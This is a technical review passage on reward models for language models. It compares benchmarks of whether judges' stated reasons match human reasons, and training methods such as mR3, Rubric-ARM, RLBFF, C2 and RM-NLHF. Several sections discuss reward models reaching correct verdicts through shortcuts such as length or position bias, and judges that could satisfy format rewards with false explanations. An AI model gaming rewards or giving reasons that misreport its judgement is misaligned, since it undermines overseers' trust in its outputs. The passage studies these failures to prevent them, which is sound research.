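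*RightDiff*, published in November 2026, supports this explanation because it applies both kinds of measure to one model. On a rebuilt version of HelpSteer3, a model working from a prompt alone reached 68.2% accuracy and found 42.1% of the core human evidence. Its spurious correctness was 27.6%, so although it missed more than half of that evidence, it found enough for about 72% of its correct verdicts to count as sound.

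That can't explain the gap between the two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since both are shares of correct verdicts. The choice of reference may explain part of it. Gemini 3 Pro's merged references put objective errors ahead of nitpicks, and another strong model may well do the same unprompted. The original comments are less tidy and harder to match. The two studies also used different graders and different standards for a pass, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

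Spurious correctness comes closer to measuring whether a model was right by luck, while Rationale Consistency is better for measuring whether the model's reasons cover everything people notice, including faults in the better answer.

### How far to trust the graders

All these figures depend on a language model judging whether two pieces of text make the same point. Binghai Wang and colleagues checked this by scoring models twice, once with a Qwen3 model as the grader and once with DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean that one set predicts the other exactly. They also compared how models ranked on HelpSteer3-Atomic and on CW-Atomic, their creative-writing set, which had different annotators. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The main change they mention is that Claude Sonnet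 4.5 rises to first place in creative writing, which makes sense.

These checks show that the ranking is stable, but not that the graders agree with people. They also hide mistakes on individual pairs, because a model's score is an average over a whole benchmark and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Graders agree less on individual cases. Lai and colleagues compared several open models with Gemini 3 Pro as graders of the same rationales, using F1, which combines the share of the right cases a grader finds with the share of its finds that are right. On HelpSteer3, the best open model reached 83.5% and the weakest 76.4%. A grader can therefore be good enough to rank reward models and still give a noisy reward when it marks one judgement at a time.

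Zongqi Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and used the labels to test two ways of grading critiques. In one, the grader judged whether the critique was right. In the other, it measured how far the critique's core arguments overlapped with those of the human critique.

| Grader | Agrees with hand labels, no human critique | Agrees with hand labels, core arguments compared |
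|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Without the human critique, GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. That could happen if it accepted nearly every critique and most of them were flawed. With only 49 cases, small differences mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, 46 of 49, when it counted how many of all the human points a critique covered, but that is only one more than it got with the core arguments. The benefit of giving the grader human reasons, however, is much too large to be due to sampling error.

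Studies of other tasks also give reason to check graders against people, not only against each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three language models and three human annotators score legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did (an alpha coefficient of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). This is partly because the humans disagreed so much among themselves, which limits how strongly any scores can correlate with their consensus.

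How much this matters for rationale graders depends on what they have to decide. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on ratings of how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. Deciding whether "A goes over 100 characters" appears in a list is probably an easy case. Deciding which of several faults was decisive seems more subjective, and the measure of spurious correctness depends on that decision.

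Graders may also be too strict. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared a grader based on GPT-6 Astra with the majority vote of human annotators on whether rationales about persuasive images were well grounded. In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the grader rejected a rationale that the majority accepted. Of the 247 rationales the grader accepted, the majority accepted 238. If rationale graders for reward models are similarly strict, the published rates of spurious correctness are somewhat too high.

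Lai and colleagues' benchmark has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded every model's reasons against them, and came first. Its lead is hard to interpret because a model's explanations of the same pair will naturally resemble each other. On PPE-Preference, where it wrote the references from the labels alone, its verdicts were less accurate (62.7%) than those of most strong models. But when its verdict matched the label, the grader rejected its reasons only 1.6% of the time, by far the lowest rate on that dataset and roughly what one would expect when a model grades its own reasons. The ranking of the other models is more trustworthy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no clear advantage over GPT-5-thinking from being in the same family as the grader.

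To validate Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, Lai and colleagues took 53 HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly. Human annotators judged whether its rationales were consistent with the references, and Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched theirs with an F1 of 0.904. That is good, but if "consistent" is the positive class, a grader that accepted everything would already score about 0.75, since roughly 60% of Qwen3-14B's rationales pass on this dataset. The check included none of Gemini 3 Pro's own rationales, so it can't show whether the model favours them, and it didn't test the references themselves. It therefore supports the figures for models like Qwen3-14B much more than it supports Gemini 3 Pro's first place.

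### When different reasons are both valid

A rationale that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. For example, an answer to a patient can leave out several important things at once. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models and clinicians find the same gaps in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They tested three models (Llama 3.3, OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini) with several rubrics on two datasets. Each model judged single answers, rather than pairs, as complete or incomplete.

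In 8,725 judgements, the model and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete. The model identified the clinician's main concern in 24.6% of these, partly overlapped with it in 45.2%, and named entirely different concerns in 30.2%. Extra concerns didn't count against a model as long as it also covered the clinician's. When both called an answer complete (6,211 judgements), their reasons fully matched in 49.4% of cases and had nothing in common in 49.3%. In a typical mismatch in this group, the model named specific gaps but dismissed them as minor, while the clinician had found no gaps.

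Much of this agreement was probably luck. The models barely distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On the larger dataset, 77% of the answers were incomplete, so a model that called every answer incomplete would have been right that often, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally likely options.

Still, the figures don't show that 30% of the models' reasons were bad. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The model's stated reason was that the answer didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that could make lifting unsafe. Both points could be worth adding. DeLucia and colleagues argue that a system that used the model's advice to rewrite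 the answer would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed. That is a fair practical worry, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning was unsound.

GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, also compared the reasons, guided by examples that two of the researchers had annotated. On the larger dataset, GPT-4.1 judged which of the clinicians' criteria an answer had met. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the finding that verdicts agree much more often than reasons would hold even with a fair number of grading errors.

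Lai and colleagues answer this objection by saying that strong models usually agree with the references anyway, but their table gives a reason to doubt this answer. The four strongest models in it all match the references less often on HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments, than on the two datasets where Gemini 3 Pro explained the label by itself. For example, GPT-5-thinking's reasons fail to match the references for 11.7% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, but for only 3.4% and 6.9% on the other two.

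The datasets differ in other ways, and RewardBench 2 may simply contain more pairs with one plain error. The PPE-Preference results are harder to explain. The strong models are only 63% to 70% accurate on it, so the coin-toss calculation would make 43% to 59% of their correct verdicts lucky, but the measured rates are all below 9%. These models may reason well and often disagree with the labels for good reasons. The low rates could also mean that strong models explain a given choice in much the same way, whether or not the person who made it had those reasons. Agreement between models can't settle which is true, so the HelpSteer3 figures are the ones to use for judging whether models' reasons are human-like.

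### A newer benchmark with a reason for every criterion

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that uses no machine-written references. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English and Yoruba. For each pair, they chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. In about 10% of the comparisons, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. The overall verdict for those pairs depends on which criterion matters more, and a label alone can't show that.

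The benchmark adds languages and criteria, but the twelve models the team tested as judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are not the newest. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often, on 68.8% of verdicts. That is barely better than always giving the most common label, which would score 66.0%, largely because people called a tie on 94.6% of the safety questions. Ten of the twelve models chose the longer answer more often than people did, which is direct evidence of a shortcut that can go unnoticed when the verdict is correct.

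Mikhailov and colleagues also used an automatic tool to infer which verdict each rationale supported. The model judges could write rationales that supported their own verdicts even when those verdicts contradicted people's. Asking for a rationale did not consistently bring the verdicts closer to human ones. So a developer who finds that a rationale fits its verdict learns very little about whether people would have given the same reasons, or even reached the same verdict.

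## Training with rubrics without grading the reasons

Reward models that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons might do better if they had to work from explicit criteria. Since late 2025, several groups have trained reward models to write a rationale or apply a rubric before giving a verdict, and they generally report more accurate verdicts. Their methods supervise the rubric, the verdict or how closely the model copies another model's text, but none checks whether the model's own reasons are sound or resemble those of human judges.

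### Imitating a stronger model

A developer can train a reward model to write rationales by having it copy a stronger model's. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) did this with 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Each example has a request, one or more answers and a rubric, which GPT-4.1 wrote if the source dataset had none. The open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the long reasoning trace, short explanation and score that the reward model learned to copy.

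The team ran GPT-OSS-120B three times on each example, varying whether the instructions and the reasoning were in English or in the example's own language. They kept the example only if all three verdicts were correct. They also dropped examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, got right all five times. A model that picked randomly between two answers would pass the first filter one time in eight. A model that always picked the longer answer would pass far more often, because the same answer is longer in all three runs. Some of the copied rationales therefore probably give poor reasons for a correct verdict, though the team did not measure how many.

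Training minimises the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | yᵢ,<ₜ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N inputs, yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of GPT-OSS-120B's text, and π_θ is the probability the reward model assigns to that token given everything before it. The reasons get plenty of supervision because they make up most of the tokens, but the loss only trains the reward model to reproduce them. If GPT-OSS-120B had preferred parcel note A for its polite greeting, a reward model inclined to mention the missing house number instead would have a higher loss.

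Training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four benchmarks of preference pairs from 80.4% to 83.0%, and Qwen3-14B's from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-14B ended slightly above GPT-OSS-120B (84.1%), which is possible because the filter had removed GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which started out much weaker, rose from about 63% to 82%.

Anugraha and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. After training Qwen3-4B to imitate 50,000 examples, they trained it on the other 50,000 with GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its average over seven benchmarks fell from 80.6 to 80.4, while imitating the second half as well raised it to 82.1. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on safety and mathematics but worsened its judgments of multilingual preference pairs. It also took 24 times as much processor time.

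When the team read the reasoning, they found that the model trained with reinforcement learning often reached correct answers without properly following the rubric. One would expect this from a reward that ignores the reasoning, but the finding is only an impression because they give no count. The comparison also covers only one small model. The model trained by imitation had the advantage of learning from text by a model about thirty times larger, and a reward of +1 or −1 carries much less information than a page of reasoning.

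### Writing the rubric before seeing the answers

mR3 needs someone to supply a rubric. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, train one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and call the pair Rubric-RM. They build the training data in three steps:

1. A language model sees a request, the answers and the label that says which answer is better. It writes criteria that separate the better answer from the worse one. Some are "hard rules", which restate explicit demands in the request, and others are "principles", which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning.
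2. The same language model judges the answers with that rubric. The team discards the example if the verdict disagrees with the label.
3. The rubric writer learns to reproduce the surviving rubrics from the request alone, and the judge learns to reproduce the successful judgements. Both use the same kind of loss as mR3.

The second step tests only whether a rubric leads to the labelled answer. For the parcel notes, "The note must say where the parcel is" would pass, but so would "The note should be detailed", because A is also the longer note. For scientific and medical questions, two existing reward models ranked the answers instead of people, so if those models scored longer answers higher, the rubrics could end up including length as a principle.

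After training, the rubric writer doesn't see the answers, so it can't tailor its criteria to the one it favours. It has to predict what will matter, a task language models did badly at in RubricBench.

Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% accuracy over ten sets of preference pairs. The untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and then judge, averaged 57.7%, and the best existing reward model of similar size averaged 61.7%. On HelpSteer3, where humans labeled the pairs, Rubric-RM led that reward model by only 1.8 points (67.0% against 65.2%). Neither baseline is Qwen3-8B trained on Rubric-RM's training pairs without rubrics, so these results don't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the extra training.

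Liu and colleagues give an example in which the rubric helped. A user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reward models preferred an answer that ran over the limit, praising its detail. Rubric-RM had listed the limit as a hard rule and rejected that answer.

A reward model can still misapply a correct criterion. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the request was for exactly two paragraphs, and Rubric-RM wrongly described a valid answer as having three.

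### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

Xu and colleagues add reinforcement learning to the same two-part design, and call the result Rubric-ARM. Both parts begin by imitating rubrics and judgements, as in OpenRubrics. GRPO then updates one part while the other stays fixed:

- The judge receives a reward for a correct verdict, plus a format reward for explaining its decision on each criterion, giving an overall justification and stating a verdict.
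- The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if the fixed judge reaches the correct verdict with its rubric, and 0 otherwise.

The team updates the judge first because its training signal is less noisy. With a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's update is p(1 − p)‖u‖², where p is the chance of a correct verdict and u is the direction in which a correct verdict pushes the judge's parameters. The variance of the rubric writer's update has a similar term, plus a second one that arises because different rubrics give the judge different chances of success. The proof that the rubric writer's signal is always noisier depends on an assumption about the relative sizes of the two updates. In an experiment, reversing the order lowered the average from 74.8% to 72.4%.

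Rubric-ARM's 74.8% compares with 70.1% for Rubric-RM on the same ten sets. Reinforcement learning after imitation clearly helped here, unlike in mR3. Two possible reasons are that Rubric-ARM also improves the rubrics, which mR3 takes as given, and that its format reward makes it harder for the judge to skip the rubric altogether. But Rubric-RM had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the alternation contributed.

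The format reward is the closest any of these methods comes to supervising how a judge uses its rubric. Without it, the average fell to 72.6%, and accuracy on one test of precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 25.6%. But most of the difference disappeared when the team took a majority vote over five judgements (76.2% against 75.5% on average, and 46.2% against 43.8% on precise instructions). The reward therefore seems to make single judgements more reliable rather than make the judge more capable. It also doesn't check whether an explanation is true, so a judge could satisfy it by explaining why an answer had three paragraphs even if the answer had two.

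The rubric writer's reward has a similar gap. The writer can't put the verdict in the rubric because it never sees the answers, but it could still learn that "be thorough" usually leads the judge to the labelled answer. The reward would then encourage that criterion even in cases where people didn't care about thoroughness.

Some direct evidence suggests that Rubric-ARM avoids the shortcut of favoring an answer for its position. Xu and colleagues tested each model with the answers in a fixed order and then in reverse. Rubric-ARM's accuracy changed by an average of 1.3 points over six tests, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons without a rubric. They credit Rubric-ARM's small change largely to shuffling the answers during training, which a developer could do without a rubric.

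### Judging one principle at a time

RLBFF takes its criteria from people. After reducing the HelpSteer3 comments to yes/no principles, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to say whether an answer satisfies a given principle, such as "clarity". The score for an answer is:

score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.8 and No a probability of 0.2, the score is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The model produces a single token and no rationale, so the principle is the only explanation a developer gets.

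The team compared this model with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same prompts and answers. One of their benchmarks, RM-Bench, varies the style of right and wrong answers, so that the right answer is more polished in easy pairs and less polished in hard ones. Another, JudgeBench, contains difficult questions on which one answer is objectively correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

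| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one principle, "helpfulness" | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested only with "accuracy of information" | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one chosen for each category | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

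The Bradley-Terry model scores 25 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, while the model with chosen principles scores 5 points lower. This is good evidence that training on principles made the model rely less on style, and the evidence doesn't require trusting anything the model wrote. Most of the benefit remains when the model gets the same principle for every test pair.

On JudgeBench, the lead over Bradley-Terry shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0 when the model uses the same principle for every question. Most of the lead thus depends on the researchers telling the model what to look for in each category, which the Bradley-Terry model could not use.

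Both benchmarks mainly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test other principles. When NVIDIA collected HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators also answered seven yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it contained repetition, irrelevant information or awkward phrasing. Wang and colleagues obtained these unpublished answers for data that had not been used in training. They kept a principle for a pair of responses only if all three annotators agreed that one response satisfied it and the other did not, which left 487 samples.

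The model trained on principles scored 91.6% on PrincipleBench, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5%. The difference is about ten samples, which could be chance. More importantly, the Bradley-Terry model never sees the principle, so it can score this high only because the answer that satisfies a principle is usually the better answer overall. PrincipleBench is therefore a weak test of whether a model follows the principle it receives. A stronger test would use pairs in which each answer wins on a different principle, like some of those in PRIMEAPE.

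The team also trained a version that reasons before answering, starting from Qwen3-32B and using GRPO. The reward depends on the probabilities of Yes and No after the reasoning, and nothing grades the reasoning itself. This version did better on RM-Bench (86.2%) and JudgeBench (81.4%) but scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, below every scalar model they tested. They suggest that models trained to reason focus too much on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity. This can't fully explain the low score, because the reasoning version was also worse on PrincipleBench's accuracy questions (84.0% against 89.4%). The two versions started from different base models, which may explain part of the gap.

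### Learning to reject a misleading rubric

The methods so far mostly train the reward model to follow whatever rubric it gets. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first tested how risky this is. They had models write their own rubrics for RM-Bench's hard pairs, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics. Without a rubric, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was 61.0% accurate. Highly rated rubrics raised this to 74.7%, and poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%. Part of this difference comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated each rubric on how well it separated the right answer from the wrong one. Still, the results show that the judge responds strongly to its rubric, even when the rubric is bad.

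C2 needs only pairs of answers with a label. For each pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one shifts its verdict. The margin is the log-probability of the labelled answer minus that of the other answer:

m = log P(labelled answer) − log P(other answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller than before. The researchers keep the strongest rubric of each kind. With invented probabilities, the parcel notes might give:

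| Rubric | P(A) | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.41 | |
| The note gives the house number and the hour | 0.90 | 2.20 | Helpful |
| The note has a friendly tone | 0.30 | −0.85 | Misleading |
| The note is long and detailed | 0.95 | 2.94 | Helpful |

In this case C2 would keep the rubric about length as its helpful example, because that rubric has the largest margin. A rubric counts as helpful if it moved the model towards the label, whether or not people would endorse its criteria.

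A rubric writer then learns to prefer helpful rubrics to misleading ones through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The judge trains with GRPO, sometimes with a rubric and sometimes without. It receives rewards for using the right format, reaching the right verdict and, when it has a rubric, correctly labelling it helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and gets a new verdict without one.

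The main baseline is the same model trained with GRPO on verdicts for the same 5,000 pairs, without rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, C2 reached 87.8% on RM-Bench against the baseline's 81.3%. This 6.5-point gain was the largest of eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. The average gain was 3.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.3 for the weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT, which gained only 0.7 on RM-Bench. The baseline was not very strong for Qwen3-8B, whose average accuracy fell slightly after verdict-only training, from 75.0% to 74.7%.

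C2 also uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgement. To check whether that explained the gain, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the baseline 2.5 times as many votes, and C2 still led by two to three points on RewardBench, another set of preference pairs. This controls for computation during judging but not during training, where C2's judge was trained on nearly three times as many examples built from the same pairs.

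The ability to reject rubrics seems to matter. When the mix of rubrics changed from 90% good to 90% bad, the Qwen3-8B baseline fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. Tulu3 was less successful and sometimes rejected useful rubrics.

Whether the judge evaluates the rubric itself is less clear. It could earn the same reward by deciding which answer is better without using the rubric, then calling the rubric misleading whenever it favours the other answer. The final verdicts would still be more robust, but the judge's opinion of the rubric would not be an independent check. GPT-5's ratings of the rubrics are a little more encouraging. The average rose from 3.15 to 3.52 out of 5 after training, which would be surprising if the rubric writer had learnt mostly shortcuts.

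### What each method supervises

| Method | Source of the rubric | What the model imitates | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| mR3 | Source datasets or GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, explanation and score | Nothing, in the main version |
| OpenRubrics | A language model that sees the label, then a trained rubric writer that sees only the request | Rubrics and judgements that led to the labelled answer | Nothing |
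| Rubric-ARM | A trained rubric writer that sees only the request | Rubrics and judgements, as a warm-up | Correct verdicts, plus the format of the judgement |
| RLBFF | Human comments, reduced to principles | Yes/no labels | Nothing in the one-token version, and the correct yes or no in the reasoning version |
| C2 | The model's own attempts | Helpful rubrics in preference to misleading ones | Correct verdicts, format, and correct labels for rubrics |

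Only RLBFF takes its criteria from what people wrote about the answers, and its more efficient version outputs no reasons. The other methods produce more text for a developer to read, but that text is less connected to human reasons.

### What a gain in accuracy shows

A more accurate reward model is useful whatever its reasons, but higher accuracy may not mean better reasoning. If verdicts without sound reasons are coin tosses, as in the earlier calculation, C2's gain on RM-Bench would mean that the share of verdicts with sound reasons rose from 63% to 76%. But that share could also have stayed at 63% if, for the remaining verdicts, the model stopped guessing and used a shortcut that was right 67% of the time.

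Some benchmarks can help rule out shortcuts as the explanation for a gain. A preference for polished answers raises accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs and lowers it on the hard ones, so it can't explain much of an overall gain. A gain on ordinary preference pairs is weaker evidence that a model doesn't rely on this shortcut.

The extra text can also include another model's opinion. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) added critiques by other language models to the input of scalar reward models, in both training and testing. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised all five test scores for reward models built on either of two base models, but lowered four of the five for one built on a model that had already had further training. The reward models that improved may have learnt only to copy GPT-4 Turbo's judgement from the critiques, which would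 make them more accurate but no better at reasoning.

Writing out reasons seems to help some models judge. Anugraha and colleagues reprint results for R3, an earlier English-only version of mR3, in which the researchers removed one part of the training data at a time. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 83.5% to 71.2% without the reasoning traces, to 76.3% without the rubrics, and only to 83.1% without the short explanations, which are the part meant for people to read.

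Native speakers of twelve languages rated mR3's reasoning directly on a scale from 1 to 3. When the model reasoned in their own language, they gave it 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3-14B. This is a real improvement in the quality of the text, but the annotators rated whether the statements were true and followed from one another, not whether they would have given the same reasons. A rationale such as "A is longer and more thorough, so A is better" could score well on both scales.

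## Training that rewards reasons matching the human ones

In early 2026, three research groups published methods for training reward models that reward the model's reasons as well as its verdict. All three compare the model's reasons with a human or reference rationale. They differ in how they score a partial match and in how much reward they give a correct verdict based on wrong reasons.

### Three reward functions

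Binghai Wang and colleagues ask the reward model to predict which answer human experts will prefer. It lists its reasons, the most important first, and then gives its verdict. A rationale grader matches the list one-to-one with the human atomic reasons, much as it does for their Rationale Consistency score. The reward is:

reward = AP × V

V is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. AP is average precision, a measure from research on search engines, where relevant results should come near the top:

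AP = (sum of P(k) over every rank k at which the model's reason matches a human one) ÷ H

H is the number of human reasons, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that match.

In R-Align, Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the grader accepts the rationale, and 0 otherwise. The grader accepts a rationale only if it names the decisive factors in the reference rationale.

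Zongqi Wang and colleagues, who call their method RM-NLHF, treat good reasons as a bonus:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is correct
- 1 + λ if the verdict is correct and the F1 similarity between the model's critique and the human one is above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. F1 = 2m/(H + M), where m is the number of matches, H the number of human arguments and M the number of model arguments. The grader, GPT-5 mini, counts only core arguments, those strong enough to decide the comparison by themselves. If the human points out a fatal error, that error is the only human argument counted.

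### One judgement under all three rewards

The Tips advertisements make a convenient test case because the human judges, who preferred B, gave four reasons: three faults in A and one in B. Suppose a reward model also prefers B and gives these five reasons, which are invented:

| Rank | Model's reason | Matches a human reason? | P(k) at a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A never mentions the name Tips | Yes | 1/1 |
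| 2 | B labels each option clearly | No | |
| 3 | A goes over 100 characters | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | 3/4 |
| 5 | B's emoji make it more appealing | No | |

Average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 ≈ 0.60, and F1 is (2 × 3)/(4 + 5) ≈ 0.67. If the model had put the labels and the emoji first, the matches would be at ranks 3, 4 and 5. Average precision would fall to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 ≈ 0.36, while F1 would stay the same because it doesn't depend on order.

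| Judgement | AP × V | R-Align | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, matches at ranks 1, 3 and 4 | 0.60 | 1 if they include what decided the comparison, otherwise 0 | 1 + λ |
| Correct verdict, matches at ranks 3, 4 and 5 | 0.36 | The same | 1 + λ |
| Correct verdict, no matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, any matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Align's grader would probably accept the rationale in either order, since the missing product name is likely to count as decisive.

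The RM-NLHF column assumes that all nine reasons count as core arguments. If GPT-5 mini classed the missing product name as a fatal error, the human side would shrink to one argument. F1 would be 2/(1 + 5) ≈ 0.33, and the model would lose its bonus even though it named the error first. In such cases the model can add at most one other core argument and still earn the bonus, because two others bring F1 down to exactly 0.5. The rule therefore favours short critiques that focus on the worst fault.

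### What the model learns from each reward

Under GRPO, which both Wang teams use, only the differences within a group of judgements matter. The four judgements of the parcel notes from the background section would get these advantages, taking λ as 0.5 and assuming that the first judgement lists the house number and the hour as separate reasons:

| Reason written | Verdict | Verdict-only | AP × V | RM-NLHF |
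|---|---|---|---|---|
| B leaves out the house number and the hour | A | +0.58 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| A is longer and more thorough | A | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| A has the more polite greeting | A | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.23 |
| B is friendlier | B | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.61 |

The multiplied reward discourages "A is longer" exactly as much as it discourages a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF still encourages it, though less than it encourages the human reasons. R-Align would give these four judgements the same rewards as AP × V, but it trains with proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't compare judgements within a group.

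If none of the judgements on a hard pair contains a matching reason, multiplying makes every reward 0, so the model learns nothing from the pair even if some verdicts were right and others wrong. With RM-NLHF, it would still learn the verdict. This problem probably matters little for R-Align, since the untrained models already earned the full reward on about 40% to 45% of HelpSteer3 pairs.

When every verdict in a group is correct, verdict-only training teaches the model nothing, but all three rewards still help. RM-NLHF's bonus then has the same effect however small λ is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as 1.01, 1, 1 and 1.

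### How reasons change under verdict-only training

To test their reward, Binghai Wang and colleagues turned all of HelpSteer3's human comments into atomic reasons and trained two versions of the same models, changing only the reward. One version was rewarded only for its verdicts, and the other was also rewarded for reasons that matched the human ones. The two earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training, but the verdict-only version's reasons matched the human ones less and less, and its rationale score ended about 24% below the other version's.

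Tests after training confirmed that verdict-only training lowered Rationale Consistency, the average share of human reasons that a model finds, from 0.25 to 0.21. Training with the combined reward raised it to 0.37, not far below the roughly 0.4 reached by the best of the 19 large models.

The team also had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0% under verdict-only training but fell to 0.05% under the combined reward. Verdict-only training also led to more reasons about style alone and more claims that nobody could check against the answers. The verdict-only model was more likely to write that the code had a logical error, or that B was more detailed, where the untrained model might have said which line of code was wrong.

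Binghai Wang and colleagues think the model stops checking carefully because easier cues earn almost the same reward. They also suggest that it often picks the winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but the rise in praise doesn't establish it. Vague praise fits any verdict, so a model could use more of it without changing how it decides.

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of their two models. Verdict-only training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's spurious correctness by seven to nine percentage points on all three datasets. The eight-billion-parameter model hardly changed, with differences between −1.2 and +2.2 points, so verdict-only training evidently doesn't always make reasons worse.

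*RightDiff* is a later test by a different team. Its reward model first learnt to imitate a much larger Qwen model's judgements, then had 200 steps of reinforcement learning. When this training rewarded only the verdict, the model found less of the core evidence than before, and its spurious correctness doubled.

| Study and measure | Before reinforcement learning | After verdict-only training | After training with a rationale reward |
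|---|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues: human reasons found, HelpSteer3-Atomic | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Binghai Wang and colleagues: human reasons found, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B: spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| *RightDiff*: core evidence found, rebuilt HelpSteer3 | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |
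| *RightDiff*: spurious correctness, rebuilt HelpSteer3 | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

Every reward model in the table is a Qwen model, so the decline might be weaker or stronger in other families. A similar decline occurs outside reinforcement learning. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge that improves by reflecting on its disagreements with human raters. In a version that reviewed only mismatched labels, agreement between the judge's reasons and the raters' reasons collapsed in every iteration on one of the three criteria tested. The grader that measured this agreement matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of rationales, but those pairs covered only items that both the judge and the human had marked as failing.

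### Effects on the accuracy of verdicts

A rationale reward could improve reasons at the expense of verdicts. In the controlled comparisons, accuracy mostly rose, though by very different amounts:

| Study | Reward model | Test | Verdict-only (%) | With rationale reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| | | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
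| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| | | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
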